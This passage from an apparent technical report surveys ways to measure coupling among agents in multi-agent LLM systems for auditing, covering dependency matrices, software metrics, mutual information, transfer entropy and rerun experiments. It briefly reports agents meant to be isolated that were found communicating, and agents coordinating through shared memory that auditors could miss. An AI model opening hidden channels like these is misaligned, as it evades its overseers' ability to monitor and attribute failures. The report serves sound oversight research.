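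Tool descriptions are a weaker source. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code. The tools came from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to find and call tools. An automated checker built on a language model judged that 9.93% of the descriptions did not match the code. In one illustrative example, a weather tool also saves the city the user asked about and updates the user's profile. If R and C both used a tool like this, R's queries might affect what C received, and the description would not show this. Most of the mismatches were about the tool's function, especially descriptions that claimed more than the tool could do, so the share of tools with a hidden link is probably well below 10%.

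Traces show which links carried information, but only in the recorded runs. They are essential for agents that choose their tools or partners during a run. For these systems, the share of runs that used each link is more informative than a 1 or a 0 for whether the link exists. Researchers have also tried to recover the topology from traces alone.

Shared memory is easy to miss in a trace that logs only messages. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) reports that most of the multi-agent coding systems it surveyed had no explicit representation of their shared state and conveyed it only partly, through files, tests and logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name in a shared file system. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof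 that the list existed, so the mistake spread without any messages, and four agents spent four days looking for the list.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this kind of link. Each run had four agents, two of which held complementary halves of a calculation. The instructions described a data store as each agent's own scratch space and never mentioned other agents. When the store was in fact shared, both agents with halves of the calculation found the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When the stores were private, they never found it in either version. An auditor who relied on the instructions to map the shared-store system would have shown the four agents as unconnected.

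The experiment also shows that a structural link is a poor guide to its effect. A GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs when the instructions told agents to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 when they didn't. The matrix would have been the same in both cases because the store was still there. Some reads had no effect. For example, one agent read another's answer to a different problem, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own.

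Interviews can uncover links that no single program contains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports from industry consultations that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, but agents working for different people may still interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Interviews are limited because people mostly know their own part of the system. Neumann and Singh make the same point about supply chains, where each company can usually see only the components it manages.

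### Common models and closed suppliers

A map of who reads what also leaves out the statistical coupling between agents that run the same model, or between those agents and an AI auditor that runs it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls the resulting failures monoculture collapse. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent agents, found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A separate matrix should record which agents share a model. If all five agents in the example use the same one, every pair is marked in that matrix, however few messages they exchange.

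Closed suppliers are harder to deal with because the auditor may not know whether a link exists. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Some major model developers did not supply the report requested for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so its researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves. Even a model's identity can be hard to confirm. An operator can compute a digital fingerprint of an open model's weights, but has to rely on the provider's word that a closed model has not changed.

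An auditor should mark such cells as unknown instead of entering 0, because zeros would lower the coupling score when suppliers disclose less. Suppose R and T in the original system both come from an outside supplier, and the auditor cannot find out whether they share stored data. The two cells that link R and T are then unknown, and the system has between 6 and 8 of its 20 possible links, or 30% to 40%.

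### Declared parts and real parts

A declared map can be wrong even about whether agents are connected. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The opposite error is to list parts that do nothing. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an agent system documented as having 25 mechanisms, with names such as "causal reasoning" and "theory of mind". They checked what each module computed and whether the result reached any output, and found that none of the 25 influenced what the program did next. In 18, the result never reached any output. Four others contributed only decorative text or unused metadata, and the remaining three discarded their results, never read them, or reported simulated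 actions as successes.

They classified only three modules as real algorithms, and the program either left their results unconnected or discarded them. That count is somewhat strict, because a planning module also contained a real search procedure that defects around it caused to fail. After repairs, its success rate on 36 test tasks rose from 3% to 100%.

The audit covers one system that the researchers did not choose at random, so the figure of 18 out of 25 is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The initial judgements also came from language-model agents, and nobody measured how consistent they were. But experiments on 11 of the modules contradicted none of those judgements.

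The most worrying modules for a coupling score are those that only appear to be connected. One module was linked to four others but never called them. Another was supposed to combine information from across the system, but gave the same score to 200 different sets of module contents. A matrix drawn from the code could count all of these as links. The declared design also omitted the one real side effect between modules. A memory module kept resetting the program's shared random-number generator, which changed other modules' random choices.

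## Counting dependencies with software metrics

Software engineers have long turned maps of dependencies into scores. These scores are easy to compute from a dependency matrix or the source code alone. Researchers have tested several of them on real programs, but they used the scores to predict faults and maintenance work, so the results apply only indirectly to audits.

### Scores for a single component

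The simplest scores count direct links. A component's fan-in is the number of other components that depend on it, and its fan-out is the number it depends on. In the example system of five agents, the coder C reads the planner P and the researcher R, so its fan-out is 2. The tester T and the report writer W both read C, so its fan-in is also 2.

Instability combines the two counts:

instability = fan-out / (fan-in + fan-out)

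Instability runs from 0, for a component that depends on nothing, to 1, for a component that nothing depends on. It is called instability because a component with many dependencies may have to change whenever one of them does. C has an instability of 2/4, or 0.5.

Other metrics come from object-oriented programming, where a class is a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, define coupling between objects (CBO) as the number of other classes to which a class is coupled, in either direction. Treating each agent as a class gives these scores:

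| Agent | Fan-in | Fan-out | Instability | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| W | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

C has the highest CBO of any agent, but its instability is the same as R's and T's, because instability is a ratio and all three have the same balance of incoming and outgoing links. P and W have the same CBO, although a mistake by P can affect every other agent and a mistake by W can affect none. These counts also can't be used to detect a loop. When P starts reading T in variant two, it creates a loop, but P's fan-out and T's fan-in each rise by one, as they would for any other new link.

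Response for a class (RFC) counts the functions in a class plus the functions that they call directly. The matrix alone is not enough to compute RFC, because the matrix records agents, not functions. Suppose C's program has four functions, which call six others: one that fetches the plan, one that fetches R's findings, one that queries the language model, and three tools. C's RFC is then 10. If a programmer splits each of C's four functions in two without adding outside calls, RFC rises to 14, because it measures size as well as coupling.

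### Propagation cost

Propagation cost measures coupling across a whole system. It is the share of all ordered pairs of components, including each component paired with itself, in which the first depends on the second directly or indirectly. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, interpret it as the average share of a system that a change to one randomly chosen component could affect. It does not measure whether errors actually spread along these dependencies.

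They compute it by raising the dependency matrix to successive powers. The matrix contains the direct links, its square contains the links through one intermediary, and so on. In the example, 5 pairs consist of an agent and itself, 6 are direct links, and 4 are indirect, because T and W each depend on P and R through C. That makes 15 of 25 pairs, or 60%.

| System | Direct links | Dependent pairs | Propagation cost |
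|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| Variant two, with feedback from T to P | 7 | 21 of 25 | 84% |
| Variant three, with shared memory | 16 | 36 of 36 | 100% |

The single feedback link adds six pairs because it puts P, R, C and T in a loop, where each depends on all the others. In a larger, 12-component example from Sturtevant's *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), adding two careless links, one of which closed a long loop, raised the share of possible direct links in use from 33% to 34% and the propagation cost from 56% to 100%. Sturtevant also generated 10,000 random systems with the same numbers of components and links as the original. Their propagation costs ranged from 51% to 100%, averaging 94%, so the arrangement of links can matter far more than their number.

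This sensitivity to loops becomes a weakness when agents share a memory. If every agent reads and writes the same store, each depends on all the others through it, and propagation cost is 100% whether the agents exchange messages at every step or never. The metric can't rank such systems, which are common enough to make this a serious limitation. An auditor could compute the score both with and without the store. For variant three, this gives 100% and 60%, and the auditor can still use the lower score to compare patterns of messages.

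Systems without loops can also have the same propagation cost. It is 60% for a chain of five agents in which each reads only the one before it, for a system in which each agent reads all the earlier ones, and for the example system. If each agent has four possible states, as in the earlier argument from joint states, checking the last agent alone takes 16 checks in the chain, 64 in the example system, and 1,024 in the system where each agent reads all the earlier ones. Propagation cost measures how far an influence could travel, but the number of checks depends on how many influences meet at each agent, so fan-out is a better guide to that number.

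Like the share of possible links, the score changes with the size of the units. Splitting C into three parts lowers it from 60% to 53%, and merging P and W raises it to 100%.

### Architecture, defects and productivity

MacCormack and colleagues compared open-source programs with similar programs from more tightly knit organisations, mostly commercial firms. They expected loosely organised volunteers to produce more modular software, and the open-source program had the lower propagation cost in all five product categories. In personal finance software, propagation cost was 7.7% for the open-source program and 47.1% for its counterpart, although the two had almost the same number of source files. The open-source spreadsheet had a larger share of direct links than its counterpart but less than half the propagation cost (24% against 54%), which again suggests that the pattern of links matters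 more than the number.

The study shows that propagation cost varies widely among real programs that do similar jobs, as a useful predictor must. But it did not test whether the score predicts anything about maintenance work, only whether the organisation predicts the score. It also reports that propagation cost stayed constant or fell as programs grew, in every program analysed. Comparing a small system with a large one could therefore be misleading, even though the score is a percentage.

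Sturtevant tested whether the pattern of dependencies predicts later problems. He studied eight releases of a commercial product with roughly 10,000 to 14,000 C++ source files. For each file, he counted the files that depended on it and the files it depended on, directly or indirectly. Files with high counts in both directions formed the "core", and those with low counts in both formed the periphery. In variant two of the example, the loop would put P, R, C and T in the core, but W would be outside it because no other agent reads its output.

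A typical core file needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as a typical peripheral file of the same size, age and branching complexity, with the same number of other changes. This difference remained when Sturtevant added direct fan-in and fan-out to the model. Fan-out also helped to predict bug fixes, but fan-in generally did not.

He then compared each developer's output across releases and found that developers wrote fewer lines of code when more of their work was in the core. He puts the drop at up to 50%, but the coefficient in his model of total output implies a drop of about a third for a developer who moves from no core work to only core work. For bug fixing alone, the implied drop is about 43%. This result is the most relevant to auditing, because a developer has to find a fault before fixing it. However, lines of code are a crude measure of that work, since a fault that takes a week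 to find may take one line to fix.

All of this evidence comes from a single firm, and many of the same files appear in all eight releases, so it is weaker than 94,364 independent observations would be. Sturtevant also compared files within one codebase rather than comparing different systems. His results support using a coupling score to decide which components of a system to examine first. They provide much less evidence about whether a system with a propagation cost of 84% is harder to audit than one at 60%.

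### The size confound

Larger components tend to have more links and more faults because they contain more code. A coupling score can therefore appear to predict faults when it is really measuring size.

El Emam and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They studied 174 classes from a telecommunications framework, 70 of which had caused failures in use. The correlation with lines of code was 0.88 for RFC and 0.46 for CBO. An increase of one standard deviation in CBO multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.39 before they controlled for size, but by only 1.02 afterwards, which is practically no effect. For RFC, the multiplier fell from 1.84 to 0.73, which was not reliably different from 1. None of the metrics they tested predicted faults once they controlled for size.

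They described these results as "not the last word". When they reanalysed data on 32 classes from another telecommunications system, several design metrics, such as how often a class read or wrote data, still predicted defects after they controlled for size. The main study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect of RFC, because RFC and size are so closely related that few classes can have a high RFC and little code. But the confound also appeared outside that framework. According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a later study in 2014 found it for most object-oriented metrics.

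One way to remove the effect of size is partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related after allowing for a third. If x is the metric, y the outcome and z the size, the formula is

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a coupling score has a correlation of 0.50 with audit time, and size has a correlation of 0.70 with the score and 0.60 with audit time. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 between the score and audit time. The partial correlation between them, controlling for size, is (0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.64), or about 0.14. The score accounts for 25% of the variation in audit time before controlling for size, but only about 2% of the variation that size leaves unexplained. If the score's correlation with size were 0.46, like that of CBO, the partial correlation would be 0.32.

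Some researchers think this correction goes too far. In a reply to El Emam and colleagues, Evanco (2003) objects that a confounder has to come causally before the metric, whereas developers can measure many object-oriented metrics as early as they can measure size. The objection has some merit, because C may be a large program precisely because it has to handle input from two other agents. In that case, controlling for size removes part of the effect of coupling.

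The objection matters most if the question is whether coupling causes trouble. It matters less to an auditor who wants to predict effort. Lines of code are easy to count, so a coupling score is worth computing only if it predicts something the line count doesn't, regardless of whether size or coupling came first.

### HECATE: 52 metrics on LLM applications

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, applied this standard to programs built around language models. Their tool, HECATE, analyzes both the code and the prompts without running either. It defines a component as any piece of code that binds a prompt to a set of tools, which is roughly an agent in the example. The researchers computed 52 metrics, 11 traditional and 41 new, for 118 components from 18 open-source repositories, including agent frameworks such as MetaGPT and AutoGen.

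The study took three outcomes from each component's change history: how many of its elements needed fixing at least twice, how many calendar months it changed in, and how many people changed it. A metric passed if its partial correlation with each of the three outcomes, controlling for lines of code, was statistically significant. The study used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the components and so limit the influence of extreme values.

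The table shows the ten metrics that passed and two well-known metrics that failed. The first two columns of figures are averages over the three outcomes, and a dash means that Xu and colleagues give no figure.

| Metric | Ignoring size | Controlling for size | Held-out test, controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory references | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Places that call a language model | 0.38 | 0.38 | – |
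| Attributes used while running | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| RFC | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Slots that carry code values into prompts | 0.44 | 0.27 | – |
| Share of prompt instructions with a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Halstead length (number of code tokens) | 0.47 | 0.25 | negative |
| Halstead volume (tokens weighted by vocabulary) | 0.47 | 0.24 | negative |
| Number of prompt templates | 0.44 | 0.23 | – |
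| Compound conditions in prompts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| *Failed:* number of branches in the code | 0.39 | 0.06 | negative |
| *Failed:* CBO | – | 0.03 | – |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct things a component manages is more informative than its size. For example, of two components of the same length, one might refer to 3 memory attributes and the other to 30. The number of branches rises so steadily with the length of the code that it adds almost no information. The three metrics based only on prompts remained significant after also controlling for the number of attributes, so an auditor who measures only code will probably miss something.

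The poor result for CBO may reflect how HECATE calculates it, by counting distinct imports. This count omits components that depend on the one being measured, and it gives a standard library the same weight as another agent. A count of links between agents, like the one in the example, might do better. The study didn't test instability or propagation cost.

The successful metrics are also imperfect measures of coupling. HECATE finds memory references by looking for attributes whose names include words such as "memory", "state", "history" or "cache". An agent with four private caches would therefore score 4, and an agent that shares one store with the whole system would score 1, even though the second is more tightly coupled to other agents. The metric may work because it indicates how much past information can affect what a component does next. That would also matter to an auditor, but it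 differs from dependence between components.

The number of slots is closer to coupling in the original software sense, because it measures the ways a program passes data into a prompt. C's prompt would need one slot for the plan and another for R's findings. But HECATE's count combines several ways of inserting values. Named placeholders alone had a partial correlation of only 0.09, and the number of tools had a partial correlation of 0.01. Of the seven metrics that describe the boundary between code and prompts, only the combined count passed. One success among seven related metrics is weak evidence that this kind of coupling matters.

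In the held-out test, Xu and colleagues applied the metrics to 20 components from six repositories not used in the main study. Only four of the seven successful new metrics kept a positive association with maintenance work. They write that their two strongest metrics, memory references and attributes, kept this association. However, the number of places that call a language model ranked second in the main study, and it isn't among the four. They explain that newer frameworks hide these calls behind other functions, where the tool can't recognise them. A metric that depends on programming style in this way would need constant updating.

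The twenty held-out components are too few for firm conclusions, and they were much longer than those in the main study, with a median of 939 lines against 200. A partial correlation of 0.40 in a sample of this size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.72, so even the result for memory references is compatible with no effect. By the same calculation, the interval for RFC runs from about −0.39 to 0.52, which includes its original value of 0.30, so the data don't show that RFC has failed. Memory references have the better record so far, partly because their correlation in the main study stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 when Xu and colleagues changed the minimum component size.

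The main study's 118 components provide less evidence than 118 unrelated ones would, because components from the same repository share developers and habits. Its only standard control was size, although older components have had more time to change and attract contributors.

### Maintenance effort as a stand-in for audit effort

These studies measured faults, repairs and changes, but not audits. A coupling score that predicts those outcomes will predict audit effort only if the same things make software hard to maintain and hard to audit.

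El Emam and colleagues describe a theory in which coupling increases the mental burden on everyone who deals with a component, including developers, testers and inspectors. They cite an experiment in which novices studied a fairly large program with its functions spread over many interacting classes, and did little better than guessing when asked what the program did. They also cite a comparison of two systems by the same staff, one written in C and the other in C++. Developers found faults harder to trace in the C++ system, where a failure could appear far from its cause, and corrections took more than twice as long. This difficulty is very similar to the problem of failure attribution, but the comparison was between two designs in different languages and didn't isolate coupling.

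Of HECATE's outcomes, repeated fixes best represent this kind of difficulty, because a developer who has to fix the same thing twice may have misidentified the cause the first time. The numbers of active months and contributors mostly reflect how much attention a component gets. A component might have many contributors because it is easy to understand, or few because developers are afraid to change it. Attributes had the highest partial correlation with repeated fixes, at 0.48, followed by memory references at 0.45. The correlation for RFC was 0.32, so focusing on the most relevant outcome doesn't weaken the case for any of the three metrics.

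Developers' attention can also reverse the expected relationship between dependencies and faults. In one set of student programs that El Emam and colleagues discuss, classes that many others inherited from had fewer faults. The researchers thought developers had inspected these classes more carefully because so much depended on them. Similarly, a planner that every other agent relies on might have few recorded repairs and still be the hardest agent to check.

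Maintainers and auditors differ most in the material they work with. Maintainers usually know the system and can read and change all of its code. An auditor may have only traces, and much of what the auditor needs to explain happens during a run, when agents choose tools, write to memory and respond to one another. HECATE analyzes only the static code and prompts, so two systems with identical scores could behave very differently and keep very different records. In TraceElephant, auditors found the decisive step much less often when the record left out the inputs and the system description, but the systems were the same, so any metric computed from their code would have been the same too.

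## Measuring statistical dependence between components

Statistical measures of coupling use records of runs instead of code to show how much one component's behaviour reveals about another's. They can detect dependence that is missing from the map. The usual measures come from information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

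H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent, and it can't exceed the smaller of their two entropies.

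Suppose an auditor notes whether the researcher R and the coder C made an error in each of 100 runs of the example system.

| Runs | C errs | C does not err | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R errs** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **R does not err** | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Each agent errs in 20% of runs, so if the errors were independent, both agents would err in about 4 runs instead of 15. Each agent's errors have an entropy of 0.72 bits, and their joint entropy is 1.15 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.72 + 0.72 − 1.15 = 0.29 bits. Knowing whether R erred removes about 40% of the uncertainty about whether C did.

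A low score doesn't show that two components are independent, because they may not have varied in the recorded runs. If the planner P wrote a sound plan every time, the soundness of its plans would have no mutual information with anything, even though every other agent depends on its plans.

### Components that matter only in combination

Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of components:

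TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

It can be positive even when every pair of variables has zero mutual information. Suppose R reports its findings in metric or imperial units, and C writes a program that assumes one or the other. Each agent picks a system at random, and the final report is wrong whenever their choices differ.

| R reports in | C assumes | Report | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Metric | Right | 25 |
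| Metric | Imperial | Wrong | 25 |
| Imperial | Metric | Wrong | 25 |
| Imperial | Imperial | Right | 25 |

This pattern is called exclusive-or. Whichever units R uses, the report is wrong half the time, so R's choice carries no information about the outcome, and neither does C's. Together, the two choices determine the outcome completely, so they provide 1 bit of information about it. An auditor who computed only pairwise scores would conclude that all three variables were unrelated. The total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because any two of the variables determine the third, but that figure doesn't show which components are involved.

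Pairwise scores miss the dependence entirely only when the choices are evenly balanced. If both agents used metric units 90% of the time, knowing R's choice alone would remove 0.21 of the 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the report. Choices in real systems are probably more often unbalanced like this, so pairwise scores would understate the dependence but still detect some of it.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a similar problem. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that they match. Pooling these estimates doesn't help, but exchanging the connector types settles the question. In a harder version of the task, pooled estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and sharing the facts gave it in all 60. Chu and Shen also calculated how much information the estimates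 should lose in nine settings of another task. For the larger of two Qwen models, the calculation matched the actual drop in performance to within 0.03 bits. So an information measure can predict how well LLM agents perform, at least in artificial tasks where the experimenters know every probability. Chu and Shen didn't test whether it predicts how hard the agents are to audit.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these kinds of dependence, now known as partial information decomposition. With two sources, it divides the information they carry about a target into four parts:

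I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information that either source provides on its own, and synergy is information that only the two together provide. In the units example, the whole bit is synergy. If R and C always erred together and the report failed exactly when they did, all the information would be redundant, and an auditor could predict failures by watching either agent. When the information is synergistic, the auditor has to watch both at once, as in the argument from joint states.

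### Transfer entropy

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which component influences the other. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy to add a direction. It measures how much the current state of Y improves a prediction of X's next state, beyond what X's own current state provides. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest form:

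T(Y→X) = H(X_next | X_now) − H(X_next | X_now, Y_now)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula needs a sequence of states, but each agent in the original example system acts only once per run. In variant two, where P revises the plan after a failed test, an auditor could measure whether the tester T's results help predict P's next plan.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out that transfer entropy, although directional, is a form of correlation and not a measure of direct effect. It can also miss influence altogether. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives the example of a series in which each value is the exclusive-or of the previous values of two random series. The transfer entropy from each random series to the third is zero, although together they determine it. Conditioning on one random series reveals the influence of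 the other, but an auditor would have to know which series to condition on.

The opposite error, finding influence where none exists, can be just as serious. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy on simple learning agents playing two games. They paired agents from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. They compared each pair's score with the scores after shuffling one agent's actions, a standard significance test. With a 5% threshold, the test should have flagged about 5% of the pairs, but it flagged 100% in one game and 99.95% in the other. This happened because all the agents explored less as training went on, and this common drift made their actions look related.

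Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time preserved the drift and reduced the false alarms to 5.25% and 5.50%. When the researchers added artificial links of moderate strength, this method detected 82.5% and 89% of them. The false alarm rate was higher, at 9.8%, when four learners played together. LLM agents may drift too, for instance as their context fills up over a long run, so an auditor who finds transfer entropy between two of them should check for drift first.

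### How many runs an estimate needs

Even with no drift, estimates of mutual information tend to be too high, because chance patterns in a small sample look like dependence. For variables with a and b possible values and N independent runs, a standard approximation of the excess is

bias ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

For the errors of R and C, this is 1/(200 × 0.693), or about 0.007 bits, which is negligible beside the estimate of 0.29 bits. Sampling error matters more here, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.46 bits.

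If the auditor instead sorts each agent's messages into 50 types, the formula gives a bias of 17.3 bits, although the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. The correction fails because 100 runs can fill at most 100 of the 2,500 possible combinations. Even two agents that picked message types independently and at random would have an estimated mutual information of nearly 4 bits, so the estimate is almost useless for judging whether the agents are coupled.

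An auditor can use fewer message types, but coarse grouping may hide the dependence. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) adapts transfer entropy and information decomposition to free text by using language models to quantify how meaning passes between speakers. The scores presumably depend on which language model the auditor uses.

### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round every agent chose a number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all responded in the same way, the group swung back and forth past the target. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain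 instructions, a persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do.

The agents sent no messages, but each guess affected the total, which determined the feedback that every agent received. A map of messages between agents would have left out this link.

In one test, Riedl measured the synergy between pairs of agents, meaning the information their current guesses jointly gave about their next ones. To limit bias, Riedl reduced each guess to high or low and compared the results with shuffled data. Both precautions were necessary because even then, the pair's current and next guesses can combine in 16 ways, and with only 15 observations the formula above would give a bias of about 0.43 bits out of a possible 2. Riedl found significant synergy in 37% of groups with plain instructions, 44% with personas, and 18% with the added instruction.

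A second test checked whether a group's total error predicted its own future value better than the separate guesses did when their information was added up. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined result for all groups was highly significant.

The findings for pairs also depended on the baseline. Riedl repeated the analysis with three levels per guess and compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback without coordinating. Only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy. When Riedl kept the three levels but only removed trends over time, significant synergy appeared in the other two conditions and not in those groups. Riedl considers the comparison with simulated agents stricter and attributes the other result to sparse data. Riedl may be right, but an auditor who ran only one of these analyses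 could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which groups were coupled.

Riedl also tested whether synergy was useful. The three conditions had similar success rates, and neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did. Success at the game doesn't necessarily make a group easier to audit, since a well-coordinated group might be harder to understand than one that fails in a simple way.

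### Detecting hidden coalitions

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measured dependence between agents' internal activations instead of their actions. They computed the mutual information for every pair of agents, treated the results as a network, and used a spectral method to divide the network where its links were weakest. Repeating the division within each part can reveal smaller groups.

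They first trained twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs, and rewarded each network for choosing the same action as its partners. In four of five training runs, the method's first division separated one group cleanly from the other two. The later divisions found all six pairs in every run. When two networks swapped groups during training, the method found the new groups in all five runs, even though the swap affected the rewards only briefly.

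As a control, they trained twelve agents separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule formed a group and agreed 98.4% of the time, although they had never interacted. When each agent received its own random inputs during measurement, mutual information was practically the same within groups as between them, with a ratio of 1.01. When all the agents received the same inputs, they falsely appeared to form three coupled groups.

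This control casts doubt on the main result because, in the main experiment, members of a group received a common target and partners in a pair received another. The only other input was each agent's own identity, and the agents couldn't communicate while the researchers recorded their activations. Any real dependence between the activations must therefore have come from the common targets. The method recovered the planted groups by detecting this common input, and the experiment doesn't show that it can detect agents influencing one another.

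Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it read descriptions of four people. They treated the model's activations at each name as an agent. The method found the right teams in all five sets of prompts that described two teams, but in only one of five that described a single team. When the stated teams contradicted the description of who worked with whom, the method followed the stated teams. An auditor who used it on LLM agents might therefore just recover the labels in their prompts. Total mutual information stayed between 3.5 and 3.8 whether the grouping followed the labels or the interactions, so a single total is not enough to show how agents are grouped. Berg and colleagues recommend using the method to screen for groups that deserve a closer look, which seems reasonable.

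### Emergence and information decomposition

Researchers often call a system emergent when it does something its parts apparently can't. In their position paper *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that calling a system emergent should require evidence of synergy about an outcome that matters for the task. They reinterpret earlier studies, including Riedl's guessing game and *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which measures synergy between the attention heads of a single model.

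Riedl and Rosas's third case is a study of people answering questions with an AI's help. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, and changed a wrong answer to a right one on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest. Riedl and Rosas try to rule out redundancy and the unique contributions of the person and the AI, and conclude that what remains is synergy. This relies on the questionable assumption that an AI that gets a question wrong has almost no information about the answer. Its reply could still contain a useful fact or rule out an option.

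The proposal would make claims of emergence easier to check, but it doesn't produce a single agreed score. Researchers define redundancy in several ways, and the definition affects how much synergy they find. Suppose a system sends a report only if two agents both approve it, and each approves half the time, independently. One method that Riedl and Rosas describe gives a synergy of 0.31 bits. Another common definition, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' separate contributions, gives 0.50 bits. Full decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more components, and the example system has six once it includes a shared memory. Larger systems need summaries or calculations over small subsets, which can miss synergy among many components.

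Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend reporting results under a second definition and testing the software on cases with known answers, such as exclusive-or. They also recommend comparing each estimate with shuffled data or another suitable baseline. These checks are sensible for any coupling score based on information theory, whether or not it is used to support a claim of emergence.

### What a score tells an auditor

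Statistical scores are most useful for finding links that are missing from the map. If R and T came from an outside supplier and their errors were strongly related, the auditor would have reason to ask whether they share a model or data store. The same calculation can show whether a reviewer tends to miss the errors that an agent makes.

A score can't show why two components are related. In the example, R might have caused most of C's errors by passing on wrong findings, or both agents might have struggled with the same hard questions. Suppose that 27 of the 100 questions were hard and all the errors occurred on those. Both agents erred on 15 of them, each erred alone on 5, and neither erred on 2. If the errors on the hard questions were independent, both agents would be expected to err on about 14.8, which is close to the observed 15. The mutual information is only 0.001 bits among the hard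 questions and zero among the easy ones. The difficulty of the questions could therefore account for the entire 0.29 bits, even if C ignored everything R wrote.

An auditor can look for such causes by computing the score separately for hard and easy questions. This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agents' errors, and it controls only for common causes the auditor has thought of. To show that R influences C, the auditor would have to change R's findings and see whether C's errors change.

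None of these studies measured how long an audit took, how well tests of the parts predicted the behaviour of the whole, or how accurately anyone traced a failure. Riedl and Rosas say that attempts to understand a system module by module should fail, because synergistic information has no single location. This prediction is plausible and matters to auditors, but they don't test it.

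## Changing one component to measure its influence on others

An auditor can measure causal coupling directly by changing the researcher R's findings and observing what the coder C does differently. Because the auditor compares runs on the same question, hard questions can't create a false link, as they could in the error counts. But the result depends on what the auditor changes and whether the other components are working properly at the time.

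### Replacing an output and rerunning the system

The auditor chooses a component and a step, such as the point where R reports its findings, and restores the system to its state just before that step. The auditor then replaces the findings with a chosen alternative and lets the other agents finish the task. The reruns in TraceElephant, by contrast, covered only the next three steps. The auditor does many runs with the replacement, then the same number from the same state without it. R's influence on C is the difference between C's programs in the two sets of runs, and R's influence on the outcome is the difference in failure rates.

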